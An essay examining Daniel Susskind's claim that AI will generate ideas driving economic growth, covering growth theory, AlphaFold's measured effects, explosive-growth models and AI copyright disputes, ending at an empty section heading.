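# Daniel Susskind on AI as a source of new ideas and economic growth

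## Susskind's argument: growth comes from ideas, and AI can find them

Daniel Susskind is a British economist who writes about technology, work and economic growth. Growth is a rise in what an economy produces, which governments usually track through gross domestic product (GDP), the value of a year's output. Susskind thinks growth comes from new ideas and that artificial intelligence will supply a rising share of them. He also thinks growth does serious damage, and that societies should steer technology instead of leaving its direction to markets. Gresham College in London appointed him Mercers' School Memorial Professor of Business from the 2025-26 academic year, and he is a research professor at King's College London. Earlier he worked for the British government in the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, the Policy Unit at 10 Downing Street and the Cabinet Office, according to *Daniel Susskind*,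 a profile by his speaking agency, Leigh Bureau.

Three of his books bear on AI and growth. In *A World Without Work* (2020), he argued that AI could bring a broad decline in the demand for human labour. *Growth: A Reckoning* (2024) is a history of growth and an argument about its sources and drawbacks. *What Should My Children Do?* (2026) is advice for parents. In *Guiding Kids to Adapt to a Future With AI*, Murnane (2026) connects this advice to the 2020 book, writing that Susskind expects AI general enough to take over a wide range of occupations, including many that college graduates now dominate.

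### Why ideas and not machines

Susskind opens *Growth* with a puzzle about English wages. An English worker's pay bought no more in 1809 than in 1209, despite the printing press, the Reformation and the Glorious Revolution. Yet by 2000, real wages were six times their 1900 level. These figures come from the Bank of England, and the economist Steve Keen accepts them even in *Reckoning with Growth*, his hostile review of the book in The Ideas Letter.

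One possible answer is that people built more machines. The Harrod-Domar model, an early theory that the Society of Professional Economists' *Growth* mentions in its own review, attributed growth largely to physical capital, such as machines and buildings. But adding capital without workers, or workers without capital, brings diminishing returns. A workshop's second lathe adds less than the first, and the tenth may add nothing because nobody is free to work it. In the 1950s Robert Solow estimated that such inputs could explain 12.5% of growth, and he credited the other 87.5% to technical progress. He got the second figure by subtraction, so it includes everything he did not count, and calling all of it "ideas" is an interpretation.

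Paul Romer explained in 1990 why the limit doesn't apply to ideas. In growth economics, an idea is any knowledge of how to get more value from given resources, such as a drug formula, a design or a method. Ideas are non-rival, meaning any number of people can use one at once without using it up.

Suppose a company has 1,000 bakers who each bake 100 loaves a day. An extra oven lets one baker bake 110, so giving every baker the same increase takes 1,000 ovens. A second extra oven each might add only three more loaves per baker, since one person can watch only so many ovens. If somebody instead finds a faster way to prove dough that also adds ten loaves per baker, the company pays for the discovery once and gets 10,000 more loaves a day. If it hires another 1,000 bakers, the same method adds 20,000 loaves a day without anyone having to discover it again.

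Non-rivalry does not explain why sustained growth began only in the eighteenth century. In its background paper for the 2025 economics award, the Nobel Prize committee compared English income per head from 1300 to 1680 with the period's inventions, including the printing press and the compound microscope, and found that they did not lead to sustained growth. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the award, thinks this was because society lacked a culture that sought useful knowledge. Following Mokyr, Susskind argues that people in the 1700s were no longer content just to understand the world and wanted to use what they knew "to improve mankind's condition". According to a European Central Bank blog post, Mokyr also points out that groups resist new technologies that threaten their privileges, which would apply to inventions by machines as much as to those by people.

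Growth economists split the supply of ideas into two parts:

growth rate of ideas = research effort × research productivity

Research effort is the amount of work that people or machines put into finding ideas. Research productivity is the growth in ideas per unit of effort, so the equation is true by definition. If a country has 10,000 researchers and each thousand adds 0.2% a year to the stock of ideas, the stock grows by 2% a year. If research productivity halves, the country needs 20,000 researchers to maintain that growth.

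### From growth to ideas to AI

Susskind sets out his argument most compactly in two articles of 2024: *We Must Change the Nature of Growth*, for the International Monetary Fund's magazine *Finance & Development*, and *The messy truth about achieving economic growth*, which the *Financial Times* ran in July. Put together, they go like this:

1. Countries need more growth. Without it they cannot end poverty or provide good health care for all.
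2. Lasting growth does not come from using up more land, labour and machinery. It comes from discovering more productive ways to use them, which is to say from ideas.
3. To ask how to get more growth is therefore to ask how to get more ideas.
4. In the twentieth century, countries grew by giving people more and more education.
5. Machines can now find ideas too. His usual example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.
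6. So whether a country flourishes in this century will depend on its willingness to invest in such technologies, and in the people and institutions behind them.

The twentieth century was the "human-capital century", in which prosperity followed from basic schooling and later from colleges and universities. In this century, Susskind expects ideas to come less often from people and "more from the technologies around us". He goes further in *Growth*, where he writes that research policy should turn to building computer systems that "help researchers in their hunt for new ideas or even replace them altogether" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Daniel Susskind*, 2024).

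In the equation, AI that speeds up a human researcher raises research productivity, while AI that works alone adds to research effort. Both differ from AI that only makes goods or answers customers' calls. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, make the same distinction between automating production and changing how people create ideas. Susskind's claim about growth depends on the creation of ideas.

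Keen rejects step 2. He thinks growth took off because British industry began to burn coal, and he reports a correlation of 0.83 between changes in world energy use and changes in world output. But that correlation would also appear if growing economies simply bought more energy. Keen also concedes that somebody had to invent the engines. By his own figures, world output per unit of energy has risen by about 70% since the 1970s. He calls that slow, and it may be for the climate, but it is the sort of change better ideas would produce. His objection still supports a narrower point, that some ideas are profitable only where a cheap physical input is available, as Watt's engine was where there was coal.

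Step 3 looks more vulnerable, because Susskind's step from growth to ideas leaves out both firms and customers. James, Kotak and Tsomocos (2022), in *Total factor productivity growth*, argue that American productivity is driven by firms' ability to turn ideas into new products and techniques, not by the supply of ideas. If they are right, an AI system could double the flow of ideas and leave growth about where it was, because firms might be unable to develop the extra ones. Diane Coyle makes a related complaint in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), where she writes that almost all economic studies of AI look at supply and few examine what people will want the extra productivity for.

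### More research, and more people doing it

In *Finance & Development*, Susskind proposes reforming intellectual property law, which he thinks overprotects old ideas. He also proposes spending far more on research and development (R&D), bringing more people into inventive work, and using AI for discovery.

His case on R&D rests mostly on how much countries and companies spend. Israel, the world leader, spends 5.4% of GDP on it. American spending as a share of GDP has been stuck for decades at its late-1960s level, and the British, French and Dutch shares have, in his word, "collapsed" since the middle of the last century. He contrasts these countries with Alphabet, Huawei and Meta, which all spend more than 15% of their revenue on R&D. Alphabet spent $27.6 billion in 2020, or about £22 billion, as Times Higher Education reports from the book. The British government congratulated itself when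 the budget of UK Research and Innovation, its main research funder, was due to reach £8.8 billion.

Susskind grants that a company is not a country, but the comparison is weaker than that concession suggests. Alphabet's business is selling what its research produces. A national figure averages companies like Alphabet with farms, hairdressers and hospitals, and no one would expect a hairdresser to spend 15% of revenue on research. It is also hard to infer a long British decline from a series whose definition has changed. Haskel (2023), in *R&D, Investment and productivity*, compared two successive editions of the OECD's figures to show how statistical revisions had changed Britain's position relative to the average of that group of mostly rich countries. He then asked how the older numbers would look on the new basis.

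Susskind thinks more money alone would not be enough. In *Growth*, he says researchers spend about 40% of their time administering grants, and he links "administrative bloat" in universities to falling research productivity. This is part of why he would fund technology for research as well as more education and training.

In his case for wider access, Susskind writes that American innovation could quadruple if women, people from racial minorities and those who grew up poor produced inventions as often as white men from rich homes do. In terms of the equation, this multiplies research effort by four and assumes that research productivity stays fixed. The new inventors might be as good as the present ones, or better, since talented people from poor families now get fewer chances. But if four times as many people search the same fields, some will make the same discoveries. The proposal doesn't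 depend on the full figure, since even a doubling would be enormous. Reaching either level would take a policy that closes the gap, and the figure doesn't show which policy would do so.

### Against "build, build, build"

In October 2025 Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt won the Nobel prize in economics for their work on innovation and growth. Susskind used the occasion to attack the British government in a *Financial Times* article, *What Nobel economics prize winners teach us about growth*. He wrote that the Labour government had a growth strategy, but a bad one, because it centred on houses, transport and other things that people can see and touch. "Build, build, build" had just emerged as the country's central priority in a survey of more than 100 economists, researchers and policymakers. In response, Susskind cited a finding by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European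 Central Bank, that EU productivity growth over twenty years roughly matches that of the United States if the technology sector is excluded. On this reading, America pulled ahead because of its technology industry, not because it built more homes.

One of Susskind's comparisons is flawed because it sets many years of spending against one. He calculates that if every new reservoir costs as much as the £7.5 billion estimate for one in Oxford, Britain will spend almost four times as much on reservoirs "in the coming years" as the government's annual R&D budget. Spread over twenty years, the reservoirs would cost about a fifth of that budget each year. He also told Times Higher Education that spending £200 million on wi-fi for trains would bring about a third of the economic benefit of HS2, the high-speed line from London to Birmingham, for about 0.5% of the cost. That may well be a bargain,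 but wi-fi on trains is infrastructure, so the example doesn't support his distinction between ideas and infrastructure.

In a direct reply, the Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that Britain can grow by catching up because it is not at the technological frontier. In 2019 American workers were about 28% more productive than British ones, but only 11% more after adjusting for differences in capital and skills. Some 60% of the gap therefore comes from Britain having fewer machines, less infrastructure and less training. Susskind's own premise that ideas are non-rival supports this argument, since it means Britain can use the ideas that Americans find. But Draghi's finding suggests that ideas do not travel so easily. If they did, it would hardly matter where technology companies were, and it seems to have mattered a great deal.

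Richard Jones, in Soft Machines' *The Economics Nobel, Joel Mokyr, and the UK’s changing landscape of innovation*, agrees with Susskind's diagnosis. Britain's slowdown is mainly in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by extra labour and capital, and it has been worst in technology-intensive industries such as pharmaceuticals, telecommunications and software. This is compatible with Cato's numbers, which measure a gap in one year, not a change in the rate of growth. Britain can be short of capital and also have an innovation problem. Jones and Cato also agree that building helps research and that Cambridge would produce more if it could grow. Cato adds that housing costs keep talented graduates out of the city and that firms cannot find laboratory space. Susskind wants to move talented people into the inventive parts of the economy, which will require housing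 for them.

He would start with schools, which he thinks should spend up to a third of their time teaching pupils to use generative AI well. More recently, he told Marin (2026), in *La advertencia de un experto de Oxford*, an interview for the Argentine newspaper *La Nación*, that schools should teach AI while strengthening reading, mathematics and critical thinking. Christodoulou (2025), in *Education isn't working*, argues that heavy use of AI in class leaves pupils less able to do jobs that involve AI. Pupils are meant to learn from a task rather than finish it efficiently, as they would at work, and employers soon stop paying for a skill that AI makes easy. Susskind himself says in the new book that there are no "future-proof skills". Skill with today's AI tools is unlikely to be an exception, so a third of the timetable is a lot to spend on teaching it.

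### Firm advice from a subject with few answers

In July 2024 Susskind warned politicians against hubris. He wrote that economists still have no definitive answer to what causes growth, and that if there were a simple lever to pull, the problem of economic development would have been solved some time ago. Fifteen months later he told a government that its strategy was wrong and proposed a different one.

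Few economists would dispute the warning. The Nobel committee credited its 2025 winners with explaining innovation-driven growth, but Jones and Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) both object that nobody has fully explained it. There is also "no consensus" on how to reverse the slowdown in productivity, according to the editor's letter in the issue of the IMF's *Finance & Development* (2024) that carried Susskind's article.

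Still, the advice to spend more on research is consistent with the warning, because we can know what one policy does without understanding everything that causes growth. Haskel (2015), in *Rebooting productivity and innovation policy*, put the return to public R&D at about 20%. A finance minister can act on that estimate without knowing why the Industrial Revolution happened when it did.

Susskind's doubts about the causes of growth also weaken his ranking of ideas above buildings. To say that more houses are unlikely to transform a country's growth, he has to know roughly what more houses would do, so those doubts count against his confidence as much as the minister's. The proposal for schools has even less support, since he offers no measured effect of AI teaching on growth. As for discovery by AI, a return like Haskel's, from 2015, is for research that people did. It doesn't show whether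 money spent on machine discovery earns as much, and the evidence Susskind offers on that is AlphaFold.

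## AlphaFold: does machine discovery lead to faster growth?

AlphaFold is the only machine discovery that Susskind describes in any detail in *Finance & Development*. He writes that it solved the "protein folding" problem in 2020 and can now calculate the shapes of millions of proteins in minutes, while a human researcher would spend a whole PhD on one. He expects this to transform our ability to treat disease in the coming years. He concludes that we need "far more" discovery by machines, which is the most radical of his four proposals for getting more ideas.

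### What AlphaFold changed in biology

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, folded into a three-dimensional shape. The shape affects what the protein does and how drugs might act on it. Finding the shape used to take months or years of laboratory experiments and could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence of amino acids alone. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released free predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins, and AlphaFold has now covered about 200 million. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

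*The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) notes that AlphaFold's predictions are significantly less accurate for flexible proteins, for those with several complex parts, and for membrane proteins, which sit in the outer layer of a cell and are common drug targets. People still have to work out what a predicted shape means biologically.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that laboratories still determine protein structures by experiment, the slower method, at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold. Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions as templates for interpreting their own experimental data, which helps most with proteins unlike any they have already solved. In terms of the growth equation, AlphaFold has mostly raised people's research productivity and has contributed less as a researcher itself.

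The results in Mohnen and Gans (2026), *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, seem to contradict this. They compared proteins by the quality of AlphaFold2's predictions. Where the predictions were complete and usable, experimental results deposited in the field's public archive rose by 41%, and follow-up results on proteins biologists had already studied rose by 64%. These results and the earlier finding could both be true if laboratories had limited time and equipment and shifted them towards the proteins with good predictions.

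Mohnen and Gans find that the extra work after AlphaFold went to proteins closer to existing knowledge. But *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2 came out. It is still unclear whether AlphaFold widened or narrowed the range of proteins researchers study. For growth, this matters more than the number of structures, since another structure of a familiar protein probably adds less than the first structure of an unknown one.

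### From a structure to a drug

A protein's structure is knowledge, but it is only an idea in the economist's sense once somebody can get more value out of it. In medicine that usually means a treatment. A company that knows the structure still has to find a molecule that acts on the protein, dissolves properly and isn't toxic to the patient. The drug then needs clinical trials and a regulator's approval. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes these steps and reports that Jumper himself has warned against thinking AlphaFold made drug design straightforward.

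The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, looked for effects on patents, clinical articles and research into disease. Its *AI and science are colliding* describes the impact as "moderate and mixed". Google DeepMind (2025) summarises the group's analysis more favourably, saying that clinical articles are twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold2 as typical work in structural biology. The Innovation Growth Lab also compared this research with other frontier developments in the field, which is a harder test. DeepMind supported the study, although the group says in *AI in science* that it kept full control of the methodology. Citations in clinical articles do not show that patients' health improved.

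It is too early to judge Susskind's prediction by counting new drugs. Hassabis has said that designing a drug takes ten years on average, and that AI might cut this to months or even weeks. At the ten-year pace, a project that began with a structure released in July 2021 would finish in 2031.

### Why Susskind expects machines to go further

Predicting a protein's shape is a narrow task that people defined in advance, but Susskind expects machines to do more. He bases this on the history of AI, which he recounts in a lecture at Gresham College. Early researchers were "purists", who tried to build machines that copied human thinking. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by calculating 330 million moves a second, while Kasparov could consider at most 110 in a turn. Engineers then began to judge machines by how well they did a task, however they did it, a change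 that Susskind (2026) calls the "Pragmatist Revolution" in *Economics and Artificial Intelligence*. AlphaFold fits this approach, since it learned from structures that biologists had already solved and doesn't work through a problem as a biologist would.

Susskind thinks many economists missed this shift. They believed that machines could not readily drive a car, make a medical diagnosis or identify a bird from a glimpse, because people cannot explain how they do these things. Machines now do all three. He prefers to assume that AI will gradually take on more tasks. The economists' mistake shows that people's reliance on intuition for a task is a poor reason to think a machine can't do it. But a growth forecast depends on which tasks machines will take on next, and when, and we can't infer either from that mistake.

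In September, Susskind (2026) applied the same argument to creativity in *The Future of Creativity*. He describes how the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that a machine would have to experience joy and grief before it could compose like a great musician. In 1997, Hofstadter organised an experiment in which an audience mistook a computer program's piece for Bach. People use creativity to produce something original, so Susskind argues that we should ask whether AI can produce something original too, rather than whether it is creative, and he thinks it increasingly can.

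Economic growth needs ideas that are useful as well as new, though. A page of random letters is original but useless. Most of Susskind's examples (text, images, music and video) can be new without having to be correct. His best example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Nobody expected the move, and it has changed how people teach the game.

Mathematics and engineering offer a better test, because a proof or a chip design either works or it doesn't. In *Will AI-Powered Scientific Discovery Catalyze Economic Growth?*, Google's chief economist, Curto Millet (2025), compares many research problems to finding a needle in a haystack. A protein of 400 amino acids could have any of 20^400 sequences, far too many for people to search. AI can narrow the search by predicting which options are most promising, and he writes that this approach is already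 leading to breakthroughs in mathematics and chip design. This kind of search can find ideas that are useful as well as new, provided that somebody has first defined what counts as a solution.

Research often starts without that. *Quo Vadis?* cites assessments of AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana, that found problems but concluded it could produce research papers with minimal human intervention. The value of such a paper depends partly on whether its question was worth asking.

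In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, designing something to test, and testing it. They consider AlphaFold a strong aid to design and think AI helps more subtly with generating questions. They assume that effective judgment across all scientific tasks will remain hard for AI for about ten years, but they don't rule out that machines will eventually acquire it.

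### Ideas are getting harder to find

Even if Susskind is right and machines find a rising share of useful ideas, growth might not speed up, because each new idea takes more work than the last. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Curto Millet cites this estimate as a reason to want AI in research.

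Research effort that doubles every 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year. If AI doubled research effort overnight in an economy growing at 2% a year, growth would jump to 4%. If effort then stayed at its new level while research productivity kept halving every 13 years, growth would fall back to 2% after 13 years and to 1% after 26. After a tenfold increase in effort, growth would take about 43 years to fall back to 2%. Both gains would probably run out sooner, since faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. For growth to stay higher, effort has to keep growing by more than 5.5% a year.

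Machines might manage this where people can't, because a country can build computers faster than it can raise and train scientists. But a million AI researchers are only useful if they have a million worthwhile things to do at the same time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard growth models ignore this limit and assume that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion.

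AI's effect on growth also depends on why ideas are getting harder to find. One explanation is that researchers have to learn more before they can contribute anything, so PhDs take longer and teams get bigger. An AI system that can absorb most of the literature might avoid this problem. Another explanation is that people found the easiest ideas first, which AI would not change. Aghion and colleagues write that AI may help the fishermen but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond".

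### Bottlenecks

AI will also speed up some steps of research much more than others. Suppose a project needs four months to design a product and six months to test it. If AI makes design 40 times faster, that step takes about three days and the project takes 6.1 months instead of 10. The whole project is only 1.64 times faster, and it would be only 1.67 times faster if design took no time at all. Testing is the bottleneck, so the project can't go much faster unless testing takes less time.

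One way is to send better candidates to be tested. If one design in five passes instead of one in ten, the same six months of testing produce twice as many successes, although no test runs any faster. Clancy argues in *What if we could automate invention?* that a slow task holds research back only if researchers can't do less of it and more of something else. If analysing data could replace most experiments, automating the analysis would be nearly as good as automating everything, but Clancy thinks a large share of research tasks can't be replaced in this way.

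Mathematics has almost no bottleneck of this kind, because a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover. So even very fast AI progress in mathematics would not be a reason to expect the same pace in medicine.

### When growth would explode

In a model by Aghion and colleagues, automating research makes growth faster but still steady, though some economists think AI could do far more. The model treats research as many tasks, all of them essential. In Clancy's example, which uses illustrative numbers, the population of inventors grows by 0.7% a year, and each year machines take over 2.3% of the tasks that people still do. The people this frees move to the remaining tasks, so the human effort on each of those grows by 3% a year. If every step forward takes twice as much effort as the last, the economy takes a step every 23 years, instead of every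 100 years without automation. After a century, machines do 90% of the tasks, but steps still come every 23 years because each one depends on people finishing the other 10%.

Once machines do all the research, the result changes. More output pays for more machines, which find more ideas, which raise output again. In the simplest version of the model,

growth rate of ideas = A^φ

where A is the stock of ideas and φ (the Greek letter phi) measures whether existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. If φ is positive, each new idea raises the growth rate, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Economists call this a singularity. No real economy can have infinite output, so the sensible reading is that growth would accelerate until it hit some limit that the model leaves out. If φ is negative, growth slows down even though machines do all the research.

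Bloom's estimate suggests that φ is negative. When people do the research, the long-run growth rate of ideas equals the growth rate of research effort divided by (1 − φ). If effort has to grow by 5.5% to keep ideas growing at 2%, then 1 − φ is 2.75 and φ is −1.75. With that value, automating research alone would not cause an explosion.

But this calculation assumes that people still make the goods. If machines take over production as well, the economy can build machine researchers much faster, which may overcome the shortage of easy ideas. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research helps the others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns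 to ideas. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

Most of the disagreement is about that condition. In Clancy's example, machines take over a fixed share of the remaining tasks each year, so they never automate them all. If they do automate them all, or if other work can replace the tasks that remain, the explosion is possible.

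### Slower forecasts

Charles Jones, an economist who co-wrote the paper with Aghion, expects the slow tasks to persist for a long time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will accelerate growth. But American growth has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years, even with the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner's productivity has not risen by the same factor.

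He calculates that unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of its economy. Cognitive labour is about a third of the economy. If it became free and unlimited, the other two-thirds would still cost what they do now, and output would rise by half. Agrawal and colleagues report that 50% figure from Jones's work, while Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives 19% for replacing all cognitive labour. The 50% figure is consistent with the software example, whereas the 19%, according to Agrawal and colleagues, measures how far ahead of its usual path the economy would be after 40 years.

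That calculation is in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I*. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, their model produces a singularity in about 2060. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in the past, and they call this measurement "heroic". I would not put much weight on the exact dates.

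Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are more optimistic than that but still think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, though not as a forecast. That would still be a huge change, since an economy growing at 4.7% doubles in 15 years, while one growing at 2% gets about a third bigger. They argue that double-digit growth requires five things to happen together. AI has to automate the whole economy quickly, and people have to keep spending heavily on what it automates. Somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much of the gain. Finally, automated research has to make technology itself grow explosively, which is the condition closest to Susskind's argument.

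Several of these economists now work for AI companies. Jones recently went on leave from Stanford to join The Anthropic Institute, the AI company's research arm, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that Anton Korinek, one of Davidson's co-authors, also joined Anthropic and that Imas joined Google. Since Jones and Korinek joined the same company, working for different employers can't be why their models give such different results.

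The lowest well-known estimate of AI's economic effect is Daron Acemoglu's, a gain in GDP of no more than 0.9% over ten years. It has little bearing on Susskind's argument because Acemoglu deliberately left out changes to the process of science, which he thought unlikely to matter in that time. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. However, they completed most of their analysis in June, and new ideas can take years to affect measured productivity.

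### How much growth Susskind needs

Susskind doesn't forecast a growth rate in the *Finance & Development* article or in either lecture, and his argument doesn't depend on explosive growth, or even 4% growth. If research productivity keeps halving every 13 years and the number of human researchers stops growing, 2% growth will fall to 1% in 13 years. If AI only kept growth at 2%, it would then be responsible for half of that growth. Susskind would be right about where ideas come from, even though GDP would be growing at the same rate as it has for 150 years.

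Susskind's advice on spending is easier to challenge. If trials and experiments are what hold up new drugs, the next billion pounds may do more good spent on them than on another system like AlphaFold. He also says that whether a country flourishes will depend on its willingness to invest in these technologies, but AlphaFold doesn't fit that claim well. DeepMind gave the predictions away, and researchers in more than 190 countries have used them. A country that spent nothing on AlphaFold has the same 200 million predicted structures as everyone else, but it may lack the laboratories, hospitals and companies to turn them into medicines.

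## Copyright: who should own the ideas that AI uses and makes?

Unlike DeepMind with AlphaFold, many owners of works and inventions charge for them or refuse to share them, and intellectual property law lets them. Copyright covers a particular expression, such as a novel, a song or a computer program. A patent gives sole control of an invention, usually for up to 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. Trade secret law covers valuable information that a company keeps to itself, such as a manufacturing method. Reforming these rules is the first of Susskind's four proposals for faster growth.

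### What protection costs

Suppose a statistics textbook takes £60,000 of an author's time to write, and each digital copy costs nothing. 4,000 students would pay £20 for it, and another 6,000 would pay only £5. With copyright, the author charges £20 and earns £80,000, which covers the cost, because charging everyone £5 would bring in only £50,000. But 6,000 students then go without a book that is worth £30,000 to them in total and would cost nothing to supply. Without copyright, anyone could copy the book and all 10,000 students could read it, but the author would earn little and might never write it.

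Copyright is useful because it gives authors a reason to write. Parliament passed the first copyright act in 1710 to encourage "useful books", according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Once a book exists, copyright only keeps readers away from it, so relaxing the rules for existing works is always tempting. The harm comes later, if authors expect the same treatment for their next book. AI makes the temptation much stronger, because developers want to train on billions of existing works and training doesn't use them up.

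### From adjusting copyright to replacing it

In 2024 Susskind wrote that copyright gives too much protection to the material AI systems train on and too little to what they produce. He called the law antiquated because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, has not changed for over half a century. The treaty's age alone is a poor argument, because countries have since signed other treaties and adapted their laws to digital copying.

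However, Berne blocks one useful reform by forbidding countries to require foreign authors to register their work for copyright protection. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor whose work Susskind recommends to his Gresham audience, writes in *Zombie Copyright* (2026) that America created an "accidental disaster" in 1976 when it made copyright automatic. Before that, creators had to mark or register their work to get protection. Now a developer who trains on a billion web pages is using roughly a billion copyrighted works, many by people who never meant to sell them. If creators had to register, developers would know whom to pay.

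By October 2025 Susskind had become more combative. In the *Financial Times* he urged the government to pursue intellectual property reform as intensely as planning reform. He compared the "powerful creative industries" that resist intellectual property reform to Nimbys, people who block new building near their homes.

In the first of his 2026–27 Gresham lectures, on 22 September, Susskind called intellectual property law the most important toolbox societies have for shaping the creation and distribution of ideas. Gresham scheduled the second, *The Romantic History of Copyright*, for 30 November. In the announcement, Susskind writes that a "romantic vision" of the author only appears to resolve the difficulties in justifying copyright. The phrase usually means the idea of the author as a lone genius who owes nothing to earlier writers. If every author borrows, it is harder to argue that a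 work belongs wholly to one person.

Susskind has announced the other four lectures but not yet given them. *The Internet and the First Fight for Free Culture*, on 26 January 2027, will cover the dispute between large media companies and campaigners such as Lessig. In *AI and the Second Fight for Free Culture*, on 16 March, he will ask whether copyright should protect AI-generated works and whether AI should be allowed to learn as freely as people do. In 2024 he treated both questions as settled. In *Rethinking Copyright in the Age of AI*, on 11 May, he will argue for replacing copyright entirely, because he thinks neither more nor less of it will work. In the last lecture, *Creativity and the Limits to AI*, on 15 June, he expects the right framework to bring "an explosion of creativity".

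Susskind hints at what would replace copyright only by comparing it with Creative Commons, which he wants to see matched "at a far greater scale". Creative Commons is a set of free licences that creators use to let others share their work, often in return for credit. It works because creators own the copyright and can attach conditions to it, so it is a good model for reforming copyright but an odd one for replacing it. Abolishing copyright would also breach the treaties, which set minimum standards for who must have rights, over what and for how long.

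### The creators' case

In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to the British Parliament with more than 10,000 signatures, Phelan asks ministers to make AI developers disclose which copyrighted works they train on. Creators could then find out who is using their work, negotiate licences and get paid. Getty Images, a large picture agency, made the same request after spending millions of pounds suing a single AI company, according to Press Gazette. A freelance photographer would have little chance of pursuing a case like that.

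Ed Vaizey, a former culture minister, argues that copyright attracts investment in creative work. In *Copyright isn't dead in the age of AI*, he points out that British music generates around £8 billion a year and supports about 220,000 jobs. Those figures show how large the industry is, but not how much of it would disappear if AI companies could train for free.

The more serious objection for growth is that AI may reduce the future supply of creative work. AI models could not learn without human creativity, as the UK government accepts, and their output may compete with the people they learn from. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator may give up drawing, leaving fewer new drawings for the next model to learn from.

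Paying for training would do little to prevent this. If a developer paid £1 billion to the owners of a billion works, each work would earn £1, which is too little to keep an illustrator in the profession. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents writers, illustrators and photographers, told the government that payments to individuals would be very small. Publishers may do better. 39% of the Independent Publishers' Guild's members had licensed content to AI companies or were in talks to do so. A right to refuse wouldn't help the illustrator much either, because she would still compete with a model trained on other people's drawings.

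In 2024, Susskind defended looser rules on the grounds that AI systems cannot function without this material. But they also need electricity, and nobody thinks they should get it free. He could answer that a drawing, unlike electricity, isn't used up. That is true of existing drawings, but somebody still has to pay for new ones. A better reply, raised in his March lecture, is that copyright may matter less once AI makes creative work abundant. A society could lose some of its illustrators and still have more pictures than before. This reply works less well for journalism, because a model can't draw on what a witness told a reporter unless the reporter writes it down.

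### Training on protected works

In Britain, a company that copies copyrighted works to train a commercial model generally needs permission. The exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed letting developers train on anything they had lawful access to, unless the owner opted out. Only 3% of respondents to its consultation supported this, although many of the 11,520 responses repeated or built on template letters. In March 2026 the government abandoned the opt-out as its preferred option without choosing another.

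The government told Phelan in August that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes were workable. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to ask a minister who in government was now responsible for the subject (*AI and copyright*, House of Commons, 2026). Susskind had told ministers to confront the creative industries a year earlier, but the government had moved in the opposite direction and then stopped.

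The first British court ruling on AI training came in November 2025, when Getty lost most of its case against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because much of the training took place in the United States, as the lawyer Nick Eziefula explained in Complete Music Update. It argued instead that the finished model was an infringing copy. The judge disagreed because the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. A model that had memorised protected works could still infringe. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but the law firm Pinsent Masons expects the appeal to leave some of the law unclear (*Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*).

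The ruling matters for Susskind's argument because it lets a company train a model in America and offer it in Britain. The largest developers already train abroad, so a new British exception would mainly help smaller companies that adapt existing models in Britain, where British law applies to the copies they make.

American developers rely on "fair use", a defence that permits some copying without a licence. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copying transforms the work and whether it damages the market for the original. In June 2025 a federal judge held that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The company had stored more than 7 million pirated books and settled for $1.5 billion, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*. More than 70 copyright cases about AI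 had reportedly begun in America by March 2026, most involving fair use, and the law there is still unsettled.

### Protection for what AI makes

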